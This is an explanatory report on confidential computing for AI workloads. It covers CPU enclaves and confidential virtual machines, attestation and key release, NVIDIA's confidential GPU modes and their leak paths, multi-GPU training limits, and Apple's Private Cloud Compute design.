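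Arm, which designs processors for other companies to build, announced a third whole-machine design in 2021, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Arm calls its confidential virtual machines Realms. A table assigns each 4-kilobyte block of memory to one of four "worlds", and the processor checks the table on each access, so a hypervisor in the normal world can't reach a Realm's memory. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, keeps Realms apart and does roughly the job of Intel's TDX module. Because other companies build the chips, the customer has to trust the builder and its firmware as well as Arm's design.

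| Design | What it isolates | What enforces the boundary | Software the customer must trust | Who vouches for the signed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | The processor | The enclave's code and Intel's signing enclave | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor, the Reverse Map Table and a separate security processor | Everything in the guest and AMD's firmware | AMD |
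| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The processor and the TDX module | Everything in the guest, the module and Intel's signing enclave | Intel |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The processor and the Realm Management Monitor | Everything in the guest and the chip's firmware | The company that built the chip |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | Amazon's hypervisor and Nitro hardware | The enclave's contents and Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon |

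### Amazon's different answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, took a different approach with its Nitro System, which moves networking, storage and management off the main processor and onto separate cards that Amazon designs. A thin hypervisor remains on the server and does little except divide up the processor and memory. Amazon says none of its staff can log in to these servers. Its administrators can use only a fixed set of management commands, none of which reads a customer's memory.

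Amazon added Nitro Enclaves in 2020, which also protect data from the customer's own staff. The customer takes some processor cores and memory from its virtual machine to create a second, isolated one. This enclave has no disk, network connection or login, and it communicates only with its parent machine over a local channel. Unlike an SGX enclave, it is a small virtual machine, and it works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors because it doesn't use their isolation features.

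Nitro Enclaves also produce signed reports, but Amazon's hypervisor creates them and the signature's certificate chain ends at Amazon. On a machine with SEV-SNP or TDX, the cloud company runs the server while AMD or Intel vouches for it, so cheating the customer on a correctly working machine would normally require both companies to cooperate. With Nitro, the customer relies on Amazon both to run the server and to vouch for it.

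Nitro may still suit a customer who fears a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since that customer gains a lot if the servers have no function for reading memory. Amazon also controls the whole design, so it doesn't have to wait for a chipmaker to fix a flaw. A customer who fears Amazon itself, or a government that can give Amazon orders, has only Amazon's promise about the engineering, with no outside party to back it. That customer can stay with Amazon by renting one of its AMD machines with SEV-SNP. Whether Nitro meets the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition is debatable, because the hardware is real and the enclaves have attestation, but the isolation between machines depends on a hypervisor that Amazon writes.

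### How a customer checks the machine

Attestation begins while the guest is starting. The hypervisor supplies the first pages of the guest's memory, usually its boot code. These pages arrive unencrypted, so they must not contain secrets. On AMD machines, a security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, computes a cryptographic hash of the pages and their addresses and types. AMD calls the result the launch digest. Intel's TDX module does the same and stores the result in a register. It also provides extra registers that the guest's software can add to as it loads more code.

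The guest can then ask for a signed report. This contains the measurement, the firmware version numbers, some settings and a small space that the guest may fill with its own data. One important setting records whether the owner has allowed debugging, which can open the guest to inspection. On AMD machines, the security processor signs the report itself. On Intel machines, the processor first produces a version that only software on the same machine can check. An enclave supplied by Intel, which uses the older SGX technology, then turns it into a signed "quote" for outsiders.

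A signature means little unless the customer knows whose key made it. Each AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. AMD issues a certificate for that key, and a chain of certificates leads from it to a root key that AMD publishes for each processor generation. The customer has to trust the root key. Because AMD uses one-way hash functions to derive the signing key, a chip with old, flawed firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. Intel similarly issues a new signing key after a security update, so that a customer can see whether the cloud company has installed the update.

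An old report still has a valid signature, so the customer also needs to know that the report is fresh. The customer usually sends the guest a random number, which the guest puts in the report's free space. A report with any other number was not made for this request. The guest can use the same space for a hash of a public key it has just created. The customer then encrypts data with this key, and only that guest can read it. Without the hash, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine report from one machine and collect the data on another.

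The customer now has an authentic, fresh measurement, but it is a hash and doesn't describe the software. To interpret it, the customer needs a reference value, which is the measurement a good image should give. A cautious customer builds the image from source code and calculates the value itself. Others accept a value from the software's publisher, so they must also trust the publisher.

Finally, the relying party, meaning whoever holds the secret, decides whether to release it. It checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurement with the reference value, and looks at the firmware versions and debug setting. The processor doesn't stop a careless relying party from sending its data to a machine with the wrong software, so the customer needs a policy for judging the evidence the hardware supplies.

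### A hospital and an encrypted model

Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's diabetes prediction model on a rented server. The company wants to hide its model from the cloud operator, and the hospital wants to hide its patients' records. The prototype by Bartock and colleagues handles a case like this in four stages, numbered 0 to 3.

In stage 0 the customer sets up the machine, which in the prototype is a virtual machine with TDX in Microsoft's Azure cloud. After it starts, the customer checks the system log for a line confirming that TDX is active. This check helps catch mistakes, but it proves nothing against a dishonest host because the guest's own software writes the log.

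Stage 1 sets up the service that will check the evidence. The prototype uses Intel Trust Authority, an Intel web service that checks that a quote comes from genuine hardware and returns a signed token with the results. This spares the hospital from handling certificates. It also means that Intel both makes the hardware and checks the evidence about it, and a stricter customer could run its own checker.

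Stage 2 introduces the relying party, which here is a key broker, a program that stores secrets and a policy for who may have them. The company encrypts the model, registers the key with the broker and uploads only the encrypted file to the cloud. The operator can copy this file without learning the weights.

Stage 3 is the release of the key:

1. The program inside the guest creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It keeps the private key and puts the public key in the free space of its quote.
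2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns the token, which includes the public key.
3. The program sends the token to the broker and asks for the model's key.
4. The broker compares the token with its policy. If everything matches, it asks a separate key management system for the model's key, and that system applies a policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the model's key with a new one-time key, then encrypts the one-time key with the guest's public key. Only the program that holds the private key can undo this.
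6. The program recovers the model's key, decrypts the model in protected memory and starts work.

The prototype then scores a sample patient aged 37, with a blood glucose of 128, a blood pressure of 88 and a body mass index of 36.5. The model puts the patient at high risk. Finally, the program deletes the decrypted model from memory.

This procedure protects the company's model better than the hospital's record. The broker checked the machine for the company before releasing the key, but the prototype's script sends the patient's values without checking the measurement. In real use, the hospital should request its own report, check it against a reference value, and encrypt the record with a public key from that report. If the hospital also owns the model, it can control the broker's policy and rely on one check to protect both the model and the record.

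A more serious gap is that the sample policy requires the guest to use TDX but contains no reference measurement. As printed, it would release the key to any genuine TDX guest, including one that the cloud operator had built to steal the model, unless the separate policy in the key management system blocked the release. The policy also sets the check for current firmware to "false", although the surrounding text says the guest's firmware must be up to date. Bartock and colleagues present the prototype as a demonstration and warn that some of its shortcuts, such as keeping passwords in an unencrypted file, don't belong in a secure system. But anyone who copies this policy unchanged will have almost no control over which software gets the model, even with encryption, a signed report and a key broker in place.

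### When one byte changes

Suppose the company has fixed the policy so that the broker accepts only one measurement, and somebody then changes a single byte of the measured image. The change could be the start of a hidden program that copies records out, or it could correct a spelling mistake in an error message. The guest still starts normally, with its memory encrypted and isolated, and the hardware measures the new image and signs an accurate report of it.

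AMD and Intel both compute the measurement with a 384-bit hash, and changing one byte flips about half of those bits on average. The broker can't tell from the measurements whether a change was large or small, harmful or harmless, so it withholds the key when they don't match. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the same outcome in the company's own product, where a program with a different image receives the encrypted model but not the key. The product also withholds the key if somebody starts the approved image with different options.

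SEV-SNP lets the owner make the check earlier by supplying a signed block that contains the expected measurement. The security processor attaches the block only to a guest whose measurement matches.

This strictness makes maintenance harder. A kernel security update changes the measurement just as an attack would, so the company has to calculate the new reference value and add it to the policy before the update goes live. If it forgets, its service can't decrypt the model after the next restart. If it keeps old values in the policy, the operator can start an old image with known flaws and still get the key. A careful company adds the new value, moves its machines over and then removes the old one.

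Changing a byte outside the measured image does not change the measurement. Confidential AI ran into this with containers, the packages in which many cloud services deliver their software. Its measurement covers the machine's operating system but not the containers loaded later, so two machines running entirely different programs could present identical measurements. The company had to build a separate way to identify the programs before it could tie keys to them.

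### What the vendors promise and what they leave out

A threat model is a list of the attackers and methods that a design has to withstand. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP is demanding about software attacks. AMD treats the hypervisor, the host's firmware, the drivers, other virtual machines and plug-in devices as hostile and possibly working together. Intel takes much the same view for TDX. Both companies promise to keep these attackers from reading a guest's memory and registers and from replaying or rearranging its memory. The customer still has to trust the chipmaker's hardware and firmware, plus everything in the guest.

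Neither company promises that the guest will run. The operator can pause it, deny it resources or turn it off at any time, and needs that power to manage its own servers. A hospital that depends on the service still needs a contract that covers availability.

Both also rely on the customer's programmers to prevent some leaks. AMD says its hardware doesn't specifically prevent attacks that watch how a program uses the processor's caches, or that identify the software in a guest by its behaviour. In Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a reply to researchers who had studied such leaks in TDX, the company says software inside the guest can prevent them if developers follow its guidance. Google's review of TDX 1.5 did not cover leaks through memory access patterns. Programmers can follow such guidance in a short piece of encryption code, but following it throughout a language model server is much harder.

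The limits on protection against physical attacks matter most when data must be protected from the cloud operator, since the operator owns the building. AMD's threat model includes cold-boot attacks, in which a thief removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. It excludes tampering with the memory connection while the guest runs, and in 2020 AMD called such attacks very complex. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an interposer, a device placed on this connection, could compromise current AMD and Intel processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also kept interposers out of scope.

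Intel's position was harder to work out beforehand. Its early white paper on TDX said the design would help against several active attacks on the memory connection, including capturing and modifying its contents, and excluded only physical replay. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, also lists protection from simple physical attacks, such as probing the memory, as a goal of TDX. But eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* quotes Intel as saying that its standard memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. The statements may be consistent, because an interposer captures only ciphertext, which takes more work to learn anything from, and because the white paper described the stronger form of TDX. Still, a customer who read only the white paper could easily have expected more protection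 than Intel was prepared to defend.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is the very threat that secure enclaves should guard against. The objection is fair given how the industry has described the technology, since the Confidential Computing Consortium expects it to resist eavesdropping between processor and memory. The vendors' own documents, however, promise protection only from an operator who attacks through software, including one with full control of the host. The customer must rely on locks, cameras and the contract for protection against an operator who is willing to open the server and install equipment.

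Arm requires encryption of a Realm's memory but leaves much of the defence against physical attack to the chipmaker, so two CCA machines may offer different protection. Amazon asks customers to rely on the security of its data centres for that defence, which is consistent with a design in which Amazon already vouches for everything else.

AMD may be about to change its position. The AMD overview of SEV features lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" as new in its EPYC 9006 server processors, though it gives no details. StorageReview also mentions the mitigations in its coverage of the chips, code-named Venice. Customers renting these machines should ask for their threat model, because listing a feature doesn't commit AMD to fixing future physical attacks.

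## Extending isolation to GPUs for inference and training

A confidential virtual machine protects a patient's letter while it is in the CPU or the CPU's memory, but the model that summarises the letter runs on a GPU. Unlike a network card, which can carry encrypted data, a GPU needs the letter in readable form in its own memory to compute on it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that TDX and SEV-SNP can't protect that memory.

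On an ordinary server, the host can read data as it crosses the exposed PCIe link, or read the GPU's memory directly through address ranges that the card opens to the rest of the machine. Closing both routes requires changes inside the GPU. In 2018, researchers proposed such changes in a design called Graviton, but they could only test it in emulation because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary. NVIDIA later released the first commercial version in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Existing programs run on it without changes.

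NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this mode works, and most of the firmware is closed. Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026) by comparing NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts with experiments on an H100. For the experiments, they modified the open parts of the driver to log its exchanges with the chip.

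### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

Three small processors on the GPU, separate from the units that run AI models, handle most of its security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that starts after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and carries out commands from the driver, which runs inside the customer's guest. The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up protected memory and checks commands. NVIDIA's own material is inconsistent about which processor produces the attestation report. It is the FSP according to a company talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

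Startup is a chain of checks followed by an agreement on keys:

1. Code built into the FSP checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. On some boards a separate controller chip, made by Microchip, checks it as well.
2. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in shared memory, where the host could tamper with it. The FSP copies the first part and verifies NVIDIA's signature, and that part then verifies the rest. Altered firmware doesn't run.
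3. The driver and the GSP open a session under SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with a secret of its own. Both get the same number, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public values.
4. Both sides derive their working keys from that number. An H100 uses 44 of them: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the units that move data in and out.

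The GPU also blocks the host from most of its memory, in an area NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region. A firewall hides nearly all the control registers too. Gu and colleagues tested it by acting as a hostile host and reading the H100's 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, in about four million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. NVIDIA says a few registers stay open for managing the GPU, but it doesn't publish what each one does, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 reveals sensitive information.

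NVIDIA's confidential mode also disables the chip's debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The mode limits the server's remote-management controller to basic readings of the card's health.

### How a prompt gets in and out

The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so data passes through a staging area in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. To send a prompt to the model, software in the guest encrypts the tokens and writes them to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches the encrypted tokens and decrypts them inside the GPU's protected memory region. The answer takes the same route in reverse.

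The cipher, AES-GCM, adds to each message a tag that can't be computed without the key, so the receiver can detect any change. It also uses a counter, which each side tracks separately and advances after every message. If the host records a message and sends it again, the counters no longer match and the GPU rejects it.

The counter eventually runs out, and a key becomes easier to attack as it encrypts more data, so long-running services need new keys periodically. As of its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA did not yet support key replacement on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or on eight-GPU Hopper servers (NVIDIA, 2025). Customers with those Hopper servers had to shut down the guest and start it again to get new keys.

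A program on the GPU might also leak data by copying it to unprotected memory. To prevent this, the hardware blocks a compute engine from accessing memory outside the protected region once it has accessed that region.

Data in the protected region of the H100's memory is unencrypted. NVIDIA relies on the memory chips being in the same package as the processor, because an attacker would have to open the package to probe them and would probably destroy it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has memory chips outside the processor package and encrypts the traffic to them.

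### What the GPU's report proves

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make the key that signs its attestation reports. A verifier inside the guest follows a chain of five certificates from that key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver might supply a false one. It then requests the report, which holds 64 records with hashes of firmware components and settings, and compares them with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA.

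A report that passes shows that the guest is talking to a genuine NVIDIA GPU with known firmware in the expected state. It doesn't identify the model or the program that will run on the GPU. The guest supplies both, so the customer also needs the CPU's report, which includes a measurement of the guest's software. NVIDIA's attestation service can check the two reports together, and a key broker like the one in Bartock and colleagues' prototype can withhold the model's key until both reports pass. NVIDIA would then make the GPU, publish the reference values and run the check, much as Intel did for the CPU in that prototype.

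Customers can skip attestation. The GPU driver refuses work until someone sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation software sets the flag after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand. If they do so without a check, the GPU would still encrypt its traffic, but nobody would have verified the GPU itself.

### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

The GPU's confidential mode depends on the security of the confidential virtual machine that uses it. This guest holds the user's data before it reaches the GPU, runs the driver, and keeps the secret from which the driver derives all 44 keys. An operator who could read the guest's memory could take the keys and decrypt everything on the PCIe link, even if the GPU worked as designed. The verifier also runs in the guest, so a compromised guest could accept an untrustworthy GPU or a forged attestation report. Gu and colleagues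 conclude that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection.

The GPU is only as safe as the CPU beside it. NVIDIA accepts AMD machines with plain SEV, but Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP because it also protects the guest's memory from tampering. They list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, and say that interposers on the PCIe link or on the CPU's memory connection should not be able to leak data. The GPU's encryption covers PCIe, but AMD and Intel are responsible for the memory connection. Both companies have put interposers out of scope, so they don't promise to meet that part of NVIDIA's goal.

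### Six paths between the guest and the GPU

NVIDIA's driver moves data in several ways, and engineers designed much of this software before it had to hide data from the host. They had to secure each path separately. Gu and colleagues found six paths and examined what a hostile host could see or change on each.

Prompts, weights and program code travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. Its core software is closed, and of the data paths that researchers examined, this was the one they could see least of. They saw CUDA collect the right keys and call a standard encryption library, but they had to guess at the rest and rated its security as unknown. Asad and Grunseid later supplied some of the missing evidence by copying 8.25 gibibytes from a Blackwell GPU to the guest and measuring how much data went through the library's decryption function. The total was 8.44 gibibytes,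 about what one would expect if all the data had crossed the link encrypted. The test provides less evidence about small items, such as the settings a program sends when it starts a calculation.

The other five paths carry commands and housekeeping. Their weakest point was the channel the driver uses to send commands to the GSP. The commands are encrypted, but the queue's headers and pointers are not, and neither is a table showing where everything is in memory. The host can easily find this table by looking for a memory page that begins with its own address. It can then follow the traffic and sometimes work out which type of command the driver is sending. By changing the pointers, it might also get the GPU to repeat, reorder or skip commands.

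Four smaller leaks turned up:

- **Small memory transfers.** The driver also moves small blocks of data through the GSP. Of the 4,394 transfers that the team recorded, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so the timing may reveal the size.
- **Memory errors.** When a GPU program reaches for memory it shouldn't, the GSP sends the guest an encrypted error message. The host can see that one has arrived but can't read it. Such errors are rare, and the team rated the risk as low.
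- **Automatic paging.** The software that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU sets up its secure channels through a first channel, whose own queue is exposed. An attacker could point the queue at other commands, but SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature.
- **Wiping memory.** SEC2 also erases data that programs no longer need. The commands are signed, so the host can read them but not alter them. The "finished" signals have no protection at all, because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, and the host could tamper with them.

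The researchers did not recover any prompts or weights this way. The host mostly learns when the GPU is busy and with what sort of task, though the operator is supposed to see nothing. The possible interference with commands seems more worrying, but the team describes it as a partial loss of integrity and did not develop it into an attack that steals data. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue data as well. They tested a single H100 with drivers from 2024 and 2025, so NVIDIA may have fixed some of these problems since, and newer chips may have others.

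### Models too big for one GPU

In 2026, NVIDIA measured the speed of its confidential mode using Qwen3.5-397B, whose 397 billion weights take up about 397 gigabytes at one byte each. The H100s that Gu and colleagues used have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone would fill five of them. These GPUs would have to exchange intermediate results constantly over NVLink, and those results can reveal as much as the prompt.

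Hopper supports multi-GPU workloads through a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential guest all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The guest encrypts its traffic to and from the GPUs, but the GPUs exchange data with each other in plain text because NVIDIA gave up NVLink encryption to gain speed. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. No other customer shares this hardware, so an eavesdropper would need access to the switches or the links. That may be enough protection against a remote intruder, but it is poorly suited to a customer who worries about technicians in the data centre.

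Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, using dedicated hardware, across up to eight GPUs in one guest, but customers had to wait for this feature. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes it in the present tense, while the release notes from the same month allow only one Blackwell GPU per guest and call the limit temporary. A customer later confirmed on NVIDIA's forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver, and Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in June 2026.

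According to the *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's 2026 reference design for confidential containers, a guest with more than one GPU must take every GPU on the machine. Three B200s could hold Qwen's weights, but the customer has to rent all eight.

### Letting the GPU into the guest's memory

Guests use bounce buffers as a workaround because the CPU treats every device as untrusted. Chipmakers are now building trusted I/O, also called TEE-IO, which lets a guest admit a device it trusts. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

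The CPU's trusted module authenticates the GPU over SPDM, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the guest. If the guest accepts, the GPU may read and write the guest's private memory directly. Hardware at both ends encrypts the whole PCIe link, and the CPU uses a marker bit on each packet to identify traffic from a trusted device.

Giving the GPU direct access to the guest's private memory should be faster, because no software has to encrypt data and copy it through a buffer. It should also close many of the gaps that Gu and colleagues found, since commands and pointers would be encrypted on the link along with everything else. But the guest would have to trust the GPU more, because a GPU with flawed firmware could read the guest's private memory and not just the data the guest has sent it, as at present.

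The hardware for direct access is ahead of the software. Intel said in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, but that host software would probably follow later that year. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026. In June 2026, data on Asad and Grunseid's Xeon 6 server with Blackwell GPUs still went through bounce buffers. They describe direct access as a future direction that "is not yet shipping" on their system.

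### What customers can use now

| Setup | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 (Hopper) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not used | Deployed |
| Eight H100s or H200s, Protected PCIe | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Plain text | Deployed |
| One B200 or RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not used | Deployed |
| Eight B200s | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted | Deployed, after the August 2025 release |
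| Direct access through TDX Connect or SEV-TIO | Encrypted in hardware | Depends on the GPU | Hardware on sale, software incomplete in mid-2026 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | In production, by NVIDIA's account |
| GPUs in several servers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | No direct path between servers | Possible only by a detour |

NVIDIA also lists the newer B300 among the GPUs that can encrypt NVLink traffic within groups of eight. The biggest change is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that, according to VentureBeat, encrypts every connection between them. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, and it had entered production by June. Outsiders know much less about how Rubin's protection works than about the H100's, because the claims about Rubin's security come from NVIDIA and the study by Gu and colleagues covers only the H100.

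Google offers two options, described in Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. Its A3 High machines pair H100s with Intel TDX, but customers can't reserve them and have to use spot or flexible-start capacity. G4 machines are easier to get. They have an RTX PRO 6000 and became generally available in August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*. But G4 uses AMD's plain SEV, which AMD didn't design to withstand a hostile hypervisor. SEV may be enough for a customer worried about physical theft or other tenants. A3 is the better choice for a customer who considers Google itself a threat, even though it is harder to get.

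Other providers' offerings are less clear. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Nebius, but doesn't give their configurations. It also omits Google, which already sells the technology. Because "confidential GPU" could describe almost any row in the table above, customers should ask a provider which GPU and CPU feature they would get, how many GPUs one guest can have, and whether NVLink traffic is encrypted.

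### Training on one server

Training relies much more heavily on the links between GPUs than inference does. When several GPUs share the work, each processes some of the examples or part of the model and has to combine its results with the others' many times a minute. These results are computed directly from the training data, so training on a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode would continually send sensitive data over unencrypted links.

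Blackwell fixes this within a single server. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s with confidential mode on. This slowed training by about a tenth, entirely because traffic between the GPUs was encrypted. A hospital group could plausibly use one such server today to fine-tune an existing model, that is, to adapt it to the group's own letters.

### Training across many servers

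Large training runs need far more than eight GPUs. Ordinary clusters connect servers with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode. Data must instead go from the first GPU through a bounce buffer to the CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and through another bounce buffer to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe this route but did not measure it. Bounce buffers are already much slower than a normal PCIe connection, so this route would probably severely slow a training run that exchanges data at every step.

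According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, its confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs don't support clusters for work that spans several machines.

Trusted I/O could restore the direct route if the network card, as well as the GPU, were a trusted device. Rubin raises the limit from eight GPUs to 72, but big installations are much larger. NVIDIA is working with Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 racks of 72, and traffic between the racks would still need protection. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA has software to encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second, but this protects the traffic from the operator only if the operator can't access the keys.

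Pattern Labs and Anthropic have proposed hiding a dangerous model's weights from the start of training, even from the model's owner, but this has not yet been done at full scale. For now, a developer could keep the weights in a confidential environment during the later, smaller stages of training. Their security during the most expensive stage would still depend on guards, access rules and trust in the company's staff.

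### Training with other people's data

Confidential GPUs also let organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals want a model that recognises a rare disease, but none has enough patients alone. They agree on a training program and upload their encrypted records. Each hospital releases its key only after checking the CPU's and the GPU's attestation reports itself. The guest then decrypts the records, trains the model and sends it to the destination set in the program.

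In a variant called federated learning, each hospital keeps its records, trains the model on them, and sends only the changes to the model's weights. A TEE can combine these changes without revealing any one hospital's contribution. This puts less data in one place, but each hospital needs its own GPUs.

Both approaches are still mainly research. Gu and colleagues cite six papers on joint training from 2019 to 2024, and most of the same team published another on confidential GPUs in 2025. A 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, found that 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. Respondents listed model training among their uses, but the figures don't separate joint projects from training on a company's own data.

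The hardware enforces whatever program the hospitals approved, so they have to read it carefully. If the program sends the finished model to only one of them, the others have no technical remedy. The model might also memorise a patient's details and reveal them to anyone who can query it. Because the hospitals can't see each other's records, they can't easily notice if one supplies mislabelled or deliberately corrupted data. The program would have to check for this, for example by rejecting impossible values or measuring whether each hospital's records make the model better or worse.

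## The case for a publicly checkable service around the hardware

The three hospitals can read their training program before they release their keys. A private person using an AI service can't do anything similar. A phone could request the server's signed report, but if nobody outside the company has seen the software that was measured, the report proves only that the server is running something the company approved.

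*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that software can pass attestation and still have vulnerabilities or a backdoor. Attestation alone would be enough only for users who build and install the whole software stack themselves, on hardware that is correct and open to review. Almost nobody can do that for a language model service. The framework therefore adds transparency by letting outsiders examine the system's parts, though the paper acknowledges that openness doesn't make a system secure.

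Supporters treat the TEE as one layer of protection and care just as much about the software running inside it. They want that software to be small, because every remote login or logging tool in the protected area gives data a way out that the hardware won't block. They want the company to publish the code so that outsiders can look for such routes. They also want every user to get the same version, since a company could otherwise publish a clean program and run a different one for a particular journalist.

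### Apple's five requirements

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which answers requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the motive with two ordinary accidents that a privacy policy does not prevent. An engineer fixing a load balancer, the machine that spreads requests over many servers, might log thousands of decrypted requests. An administrator backing up a failing server might copy user data along with everything else.

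Apple set five requirements for the service. Stateless computation means that the service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. Enforceable guarantees means that technical mechanisms uphold the guarantees without relying on equipment outside the protected system. No privileged runtime access means that staff have no special access, even in an emergency. Non-targetability means that an attacker can't target a specific user without attacking the whole system. Verifiable transparency means that researchers can check the software and confirm that the same software runs in production.

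Apple built its own servers for this, called nodes, which use its own chips and a cut-down operating system. Each node has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds keys (not an enclave in the SGX sense). The attestation covers all the code on the node, so no unmeasured software from another company runs underneath.

The phone encrypts each request directly to the keys of particular nodes. Load balancers never receive those keys, so the careless engineer in Apple's example would log only ciphertext. Apple uses "enforceable" mostly to mean that equipment it can't fully analyse can't read the data.

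To keep the nodes stateless, the program that runs the model deletes a request's data when the request finishes, whereas vLLM by default leaves old prompt blocks in its cache. The Secure Enclave also encrypts the node's data volume with a random key, which it replaces at every restart and never saves. After a restart, the old data on the volume is therefore unreadable, even if the rest of the software is faulty. Until then, deletion depends on the program working properly, so Apple regularly recycles the areas of memory that handle user data in case it doesn't.

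Staff cannot log in to a node remotely, and it has no debugging tools or general logging system. Only log entries and metrics that Apple has defined and audited in advance can leave the node. An administrator cannot install a tool during a crisis, because the node runs only code on a signed list that the Secure Enclave loads and nobody can change while the machine is running. This presumably makes some faults much harder to diagnose.

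### Making it hard to pick out one user

Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a node who can defeat some of its hardware protection. AMD and Intel exclude much of this kind of attack from theirs. Apple doesn't promise to stop the attack on a single machine, but it tries to make it expensive to carry out widely and useless for targeting a particular person.

The first defence is a controlled supply chain. Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components before it seals the server and arms a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The node gets the certificate that phones check for only after these steps.

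The other defence, target diffusion, hides which user sent a request. The part of the request that the load balancer can read contains no personal information. To show that the request is legitimate, the phone attaches a single-use token based on blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it. The service can later verify its signature but can't tell which user it signed for. An outside relay, run by Cloudflare or Fastly, also strips the phone's internet address before the request reaches Apple, so an attacker would need control of both a relay and Apple's load balancer to sort requests by address.

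The phone then encrypts the request for only a few nodes. Suppose, for illustration, that Apple had 10,000 nodes and each request went to a random 40. An attacker who controlled one node could decrypt at most 0.4% of requests. If a user sent 100 requests, there would be about a one in three chance that the attacker could decrypt at least one of them. Target diffusion therefore doesn't make a compromised node harmless, but it keeps the attacker from choosing whose requests to read.

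### The log that the phone checks

Attestation tells the phone what a node is running. Apple's transparency log, a public list of approved software, tells the phone whether the rest of the world can see that software too. The check works like this:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in the log. The log is append-only and tamper-evident, so Apple can't remove or alter an old entry without outsiders being able to notice.
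2. When a user makes a request, the load balancer offers the phone a small set of nodes.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log.
4. It encrypts the key to the request only for nodes that match. A node with unlisted software gets nothing that it can decrypt.
5. Researchers download the software images, check them against the measurements in the log, and look for flaws.

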